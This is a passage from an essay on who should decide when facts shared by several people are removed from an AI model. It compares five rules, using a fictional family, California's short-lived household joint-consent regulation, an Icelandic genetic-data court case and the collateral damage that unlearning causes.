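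Computer scientists often study these problems under the name interdependent privacy. A familiar example is a Facebook app that could read information about a user's friends when only the user had agreed. The friends also lost some privacy so that the user could have the app. Deletion can affect other people in a similar way, since removing Mara from the model gives her more privacy but may also erase a fact about Tomas's life.

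### Leaving the decision to the requester

Companies' request forms already come close to this rule, and it has clear advantages. Mara doesn't have to explain to her family why she wants to be harder to find. If she has left a violent husband, the company could put her in danger by asking for his opinion. The company can also decide quickly, without learning more about her relatives.

Genetic testing companies also treat disclosure as an individual decision. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they ask one person for authorisation before processing a genetic profile, although police now routinely search such profiles to identify distant relatives.

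The usual justification for removal is that people should control information about themselves, which gives Tomas as much claim as Mara to control information about their marriage. A defender could answer that their interests are unequal, because Tomas can still tell anyone he likes that he is married even if a chatbot doesn't disclose it, whereas Mara can't undo what strangers have learned.

That answer is weaker in the case of the paper. Wei's career may depend on other researchers finding it, and many of them may look for it with a chatbot. Someone who believes in personal control would have to accept that Mara can shorten Wei's list of publications. Replacing Mara's name with "a coauthor" would reduce the harm, but this compromise takes Wei's interests into account, which the rule forbids.

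A rule that lets Mara alone decide what a chatbot reveals about her from Jonas's memoir would also let a politician alone decide what it reveals from a former assistant's account of his conduct in office.

The rule gives Mara less than she wants for her request about Iris. The company can't erase who Iris's father is, because that fact doesn't name Mara. It would have to remove Mara's marriage and her link to Erik instead, and she was happy for the model to keep both. Extending her request to facts about Iris would solve this, but it would also give Mara control over information about Iris, and the principle behind the rule is a reason against that.

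### Requiring everyone to agree

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed an influential theory of how people share private information. In her theory, when Mara confides in Tomas, he becomes a co-owner of what she has told him, and the two work out who else may know. Conflict arises when these expectations are unclear or one person breaks them. The theory describes how people behave rather than what a company should do, but it suggests an argument for requiring everyone's consent, because people who own something together normally need each other's agreement before they destroy it.

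Co-owners of a fact would normally need each other's agreement to publish it as well as to remove it, but the company trained its model on the marriage without asking either spouse. Requiring agreement only for removal favours the spouse who wants the fact to stay in the model. A company could correct for this by hiding the fact until both spouses agreed to show it, but Mara, who wants it removed, could then get what she wanted by never agreeing. The rule's effect depends almost entirely on whether the company shows or hides the fact while the spouses disagree.

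Unanimous consent becomes unlikely as the number of people grows. If a paper has 20 authors and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 12 percent. Some authors may be unreachable because they have died or changed their email addresses.

In Mara's family, the rule lets either Tomas or Erik stop the company from hiding that Iris is Mara's child. To hide this, the company has to break the path through Tomas and the path through Erik. Every fact on the first path is about Tomas, and every fact on the second is about Erik, so both have to agree, whichever facts the company chooses to delete. Defenders of shared ownership would probably find it hard to accept that a brother like Erik could keep a mother and daughter linked even if both wanted the connection gone.

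### California's trial of joint consent

California briefly barred businesses from deleting a household's personal information unless all members of the household requested the deletion jointly and the business verified each person's identity and current membership in the household. The California Attorney General's final regulations of 2020, which implemented the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), set these conditions and also applied them to requests to see specific pieces of household information.

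The California Attorney General's *Text of Modified Regulations*, a draft from February 2020, defined a household as people who live at the same address, share a device or a service from a business, and appear in that business's records under the same group account or identifier. Kinship didn't matter, so the draft avoided the question of how distant a relative may have a say. Jonas would have no say if he lived elsewhere, but an unrelated housemate who met all three criteria would.

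The reasons for the rule closely match the argument for unanimity. Public commenters had said that some household members might not want others to see their information, or might not want it deleted. Joint requests would stop one member from undermining another's control, according to the California Attorney General's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The check on current membership was meant to prevent fraudulent requests from people outside the household.

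Under that check, Tomas could not have joined a request about the household once he had moved out after the divorce, even if the information covered the years when he lived there. The company would not have needed his agreement either.

For a member under 13, the business had to get a parent's consent. If Iris were that young, Mara could have given the consent that was meant to protect Iris from Mara's request.

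The joint-consent rule applied only where the household had no password-protected account with the business. If someone had such an account, the business could handle requests through its existing procedures. The Attorney General gave the example of a video-streaming service that already let the account holder see information about other people in the home. The service did not have to create a separate procedure for household requests, so the account holder could still see that information without the others' consent.

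Verifying identities also took effort. A business needed more certainty when the information was more sensitive or a wrongful deletion could do more harm. Deleting family photographs might require a reasonably high degree of certainty, and deleting browsing history only a reasonable degree. To protect four people from an unwanted deletion, a business therefore had to check four identities, possibly by asking for more information about each person.

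The rule became section 7031 in May 2022, and its repeal took effect on March 29, 2023, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Requests to Know or Delete Household Information*. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which had taken over the regulations, explained that the rule was obsolete because an amendment to the statute had excluded household data from requests to know and delete.

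In its explanation, the agency did not report that joint consent had failed or say how many households had tried it, so the episode provides little evidence about whether unanimity works. It would also have been a poor test for Mara's case, because a company that learned about her marriage from web pages would have no group account for her family.

Projects by IF's *Shared and competing rights* describes a similar rule in a prototype that the design studio tested with users. A fictional internet provider called Squid let customers download their home's internet history only if everyone registered at the address agreed. Someone who couldn't get agreement could appeal to a mediation service. Requiring unanimity protected privacy in this case because a refusal kept the history closed, whereas refusing a deletion request keeps the information in use.

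### Letting any one person demand removal

Some facts expose people who had no part in revealing them. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz imagine identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns that he has a hereditary predisposition to a heart disease, and posts the result online. Carl is furious. He took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because his result would have revealed Peter's predisposition too.

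A rule that lets any one person demand removal would allow Carl to have the information taken down. The argument for this rule is that exposure usually does more harm than silence. Peter could still tell his doctor and his friends after the removal, but Carl can't make strangers forget what they have already learned.

A court in Iceland upheld a related claim. A law on a national health database allowed information from people's medical records to be added without their consent unless they opted out. According to *Judgment on the Health Sector Database*, a summary by Persónuvernd, Iceland's data protection authority, the law also allowed links to databases of family trees and genetic information. The data were supposed to be encrypted so that nobody could identify the people in them.

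The Medical Director of Health refused Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir's request to prevent the transfer of her late father's records. In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), she asked the Icelandic Supreme Court to overturn that refusal and recognise her right to prohibit the transfer. A lower court had dismissed her case for lack of legal standing. Gertz's *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement* explains that the Supreme Court found she did have standing, because information about her father's hereditary characteristics could also apply to her. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the court upheld her right to withhold the records.

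Her opponent was the state, so the judges did not have to choose between relatives. If her father had also left a son who wanted the records used for research, both children would have had the same genetic connection to them.

Róisín Costello has proposed a broader principle for genetic data, which she calls relational privacy. According to Cormack's summary, she argues that privacy law lets one individual decide about a DNA sample even though the decision has consequences for many. Costello would also assess the harm to those others. European courts have already recognised that such harm exists. The European Court of Human Rights noted in one case that genetic data could be used to trace family members, and in another that DNA affects the interests of a wider biological group. The EU's Court of Justice similarly noted that records of phone calls and messages reveal something about the people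 at both ends.

### Why inference rarely gives someone a veto

Munch and Mainz argue that the twins' case is a rare exception. They begin with two parts of the right to privacy, a claim to exclude others from personal information and a power to share it with them. Carl's complaint makes sense only if the claim to exclude covers information that people infer, since Peter posted nothing about Carl.

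The paper then applies a principle from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. A right is acceptable only if the people who have to respect it can, in principle, find out what it requires of them. Otherwise they will do wrong by accident or stay silent needlessly. In one of the paper's examples, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving strangely, taking care not to mention the brother's health. The friend happens to have read a lot of medical research and works out what is wrong. Miles could not have known this would happen, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for violating his brother's privacy.

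A second argument concerns fairness. If people had to answer for everything others could infer from what they share, the same standard might apply to the person claiming protection. Telling a friend where he went on holiday would then give her permission to infer anything she could from it, including things he never thought of, which would be unfair to him. But if he were exempt, it would be unfair to everyone else, who would still have to guess what their words might reveal about him. Munch and Mainz conclude that neither the claim nor the power should depend on what listeners can infer.

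Everyone knows, or ought to know, that genetic information reveals something about biological relatives, so Peter can't claim he was unaware of it. Few other facts about people have consequences that are so widely understood.

If Munch and Mainz are right, Iris does Mara no wrong by letting people know who her father and brother are. Mara also gives up less than one might think by letting the model name her husband, because sharing that fact does not waive whatever right she has against the inference to Iris. (They leave open whether such a right exists.)

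Unlike Iris, the company has searched the model for supporting facts and knows exactly how a user could get from Tomas to Iris and from Iris to Mara. Munch and Mainz accept that organisations which release anonymised databases have a duty to reduce the risk of someone identifying the people in them, because professionals can foresee that risk. By the same reasoning, an AI company could have a duty to prevent the inference even though Iris has none. That duty would not by itself permit the company to erase facts about Iris. It could instead filter the answer that puts the facts together.

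### How distant a relative may have a say

Even if genetic information is special, there has to be a limit on relatives' demands. Cormack notes that Costello's proposal leaves three practical questions open: how distant a relative can control someone's genetic data, whether any one relative will care enough to enforce the right, and how to penalize someone who handled the data carelessly but is also one of the people it describes.

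It would be better to decide which relatives get a say by how much the fact reveals about them than by their place in the family tree, which is a simple but arbitrary limit. Mara's childhood illness might have been an infection, in which case it reveals nothing about her children's genes. But if it came from a dominant gene, meaning one copy is enough to cause it, then without further testing each of her children has a one-in-two chance of having inherited that copy from her, each grandchild one in four, and each great-grandchild one in eight. A company that gave a say to anyone with at least a one-in-ten chance would include her great-grandchildren but not their children.

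Any such threshold is a choice, and a company would have to interpret medical evidence to apply it. But the calculation shows that relatives can have less influence the more distant they are, without a sharp line between family and strangers. It also suggests that Iris may have a stronger interest in the passage about the illness than Tomas, although he is Mara's husband.

This does not help with facts that have nothing to do with genes. Iris could argue that her parents' marriage concerns her because it reveals something about her family. If one person's demand is enough, she could have it removed even if both her parents want to keep it. One of a paper's 20 authors could also make a chatbot stop crediting the other 19, or at least withhold the full list of coauthors. And if a fact concerns Mara whenever it helps someone identify her, she could have the model forget who Iris's father and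 brother are without asking Iris. People who favour this rule because it protects the vulnerable would have to accept that it also lets Mara remove facts about her own daughter.

### Letting any one person demand preservation

Wei makes the best case for this rule. The coauthorship is true, it is part of Wei's professional record, and Wei and Mara published it together. Tomas could similarly argue that his marriage to Mara is part of his life story as well as hers. On this view, Mara may withdraw facts that concern only her, but not facts that are also part of other people's lives.

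Munch and Mainz offer some support, since they defend Peter's freedom to share information about himself in most cases that don't involve genes. But that freedom is weaker than a right to have a company repeat what one has said. Tomas remains free to announce his marriage whether or not a chatbot mentions it. To demand that the company preserve this fact, he needs a separate reason why it owes him an accurate answer.

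Jonas might object to the deletion on grounds of freedom of expression. The Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act* shows that California's right to delete has an exception for information a business needs to keep to protect another consumer's right of free speech. This exception allows the business to refuse Mara's request, but Jonas cannot use it to make the business refuse.

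The rule's worst results come from people with bad motives. A violent former husband could insist that a chatbot keep naming Mara as his wife, and Jonas could keep her childhood illness in answers to strangers who have never heard of his book. An exception for danger would help with the husband if Mara could prove the danger to the company, but it would not cover the illness, which is only private. Defenders of the rule would have to explain why writing about someone's health should let the writer permanently block the removal of that information from a model.

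For the request about Iris, this rule lets Tomas and Erik block any removal, as unanimity does, but only if they learn of the request in time to object. The rule therefore depends on their being notified.

### Leaving the decision to the company

A company that weighs everyone's interests can treat the cases differently. It could keep the paper, leave the illness out of answers about Mara, and ask each spouse for reasons about the marriage. It could also refuse to erase who Iris's father is and filter the inference instead. None of the other four rules allows this mix. European law already requires some weighing when a person objects, but it does not give Tomas a general right to take part.

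Under section 1798.145 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act*, a person's rights under the act must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. A deletion request does not cover information about the requester that "belongs to" another person, or that the business keeps on that person's behalf. The section does not specify whether information about a marriage belongs to one spouse or both.

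The business may rely on what the requester says about her rights, and it has no duty to look for other people who might have a claim. If two people claim rights to the same information, the act does not require the business to do anything.

Suppose that Mara lives in California and that the act covers the company's information about her marriage. If Tomas never hears of her request, the company can accept her account and delete the fact. If he hears of it and objects, the company can leave everything as it is. The result would then depend on whether Tomas happened to find out. (In practice, much of what a model holds about Mara would fall outside the Californian right anyway, because the company didn't collect it from her.)

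Giving notice would remove that element of luck. The studio Projects by IF tested this with a prototype of an invented social network, FriendShare. When a user left the network and asked for an archive of all their content and interactions, everyone with information in the archive received a notification and could choose what it would include about them. Users were very positive about these alerts. The studio warned that the alerts might be impractical, and that services also hold information about people who have never used those services.

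The prototypes were meant to start conversations, not to settle how shared rights should work. They also dealt with copying information, where each person could withhold their own part. If Mara and Tomas disagree about deleting the fact of their marriage, they can't divide it that way.

Notice can itself cause harm. If the company writes to Tomas that someone has asked to remove his marriage from the model, he will almost certainly know that it was Mara. The company would also need his address, which it may not have, and would have to make sure it had found the right Tomas. It could notify people by default but let the requester explain why notice would be dangerous, and then consider Tomas's likely interests without contacting him. That would protect Mara, but the company would be deciding on Tomas's behalf and would have to judge her account of their relationship.

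Another objection is that the company has its own interest in refusing requests, since keeping a fact is usually less work than removing it. A company that wants to avoid the work could always find that someone else's interests outweigh the request. An independent reviewer could correct the worst decisions, much as Squid's imagined mediation service would have heard appeals. Even with honest reviewers, two companies could weigh the same marriage differently, so that one chatbot names Mara as Tomas's wife and another does not. Those who prefer this rule for its fairness to each person must accept that people in identical situations may get different answers.

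Munch and Mainz suggest that the main responsibility may lie with companies and society. Companies that routinely exploit privacy dependencies could have duties that ordinary people lack, and society could owe its members regulation that limits the harm. On that view, families should not have to negotiate over every fact that a company collected without asking any of them.

### Consent to the damage

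All five rules concern which facts a company may remove. Removing a fact can also damage the model's knowledge of other facts, and agreeing to the removal is different from agreeing to that damage. Writers on shared information have paid much more attention to consent to the removal than to consent to the damage.

Suppose Tomas agrees to the removal of the marriage, but after the company runs an unlearning method, the model starts to give the wrong employer for him. Tomas did not agree to that and could not have predicted it, and Mara's request doesn't make her responsible for it either. Munch and Mainz's point about inferences applies here too, because it would be unfair to treat people as having accepted consequences they could not foresee. Only the company can find such errors before release, by testing the changed model.

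Consent to damage would also have to specify the kind of damage. Tomas might not mind if the model could no longer name his employer, but he might object strongly if it named a company he has never worked for. He would have even more reason to object if removing Mara's information made his email address easier to extract. Wei could accept that a chatbot will no longer mention the paper but still object if the chatbot attributed it to someone else.

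A company can't ask everyone whom a deletion might harm. Making the model forget Mara's birthplace can weaken its memory of a stranger's birthplace because the two sentences have similar wording. Nobody knows in advance who that stranger is, and no list of people connected to Mara would include them, so requiring unanimous consent wouldn't protect them. A right to demand preservation would help only after the stranger noticed the error, and few people regularly check what a chatbot produces about them.

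Small risks also add up. If each request had an independent 1 percent chance of damaging a particular fact about Tomas, 100 requests from other people would have about a 63 percent chance of damaging it. This could happen even if every request was reasonable and Tomas would not have objected to any one of them.

When deleting one person makes a model's answers about others worse, a limit on the total damage would protect people better than individual consent. The company could keep a set of test questions about many people, including some with no link to any requester, and reject a change that made too many answers worse. It could then try a different method or use a filter instead. However, the tests would require information about those people, some of whom may later ask to be removed.
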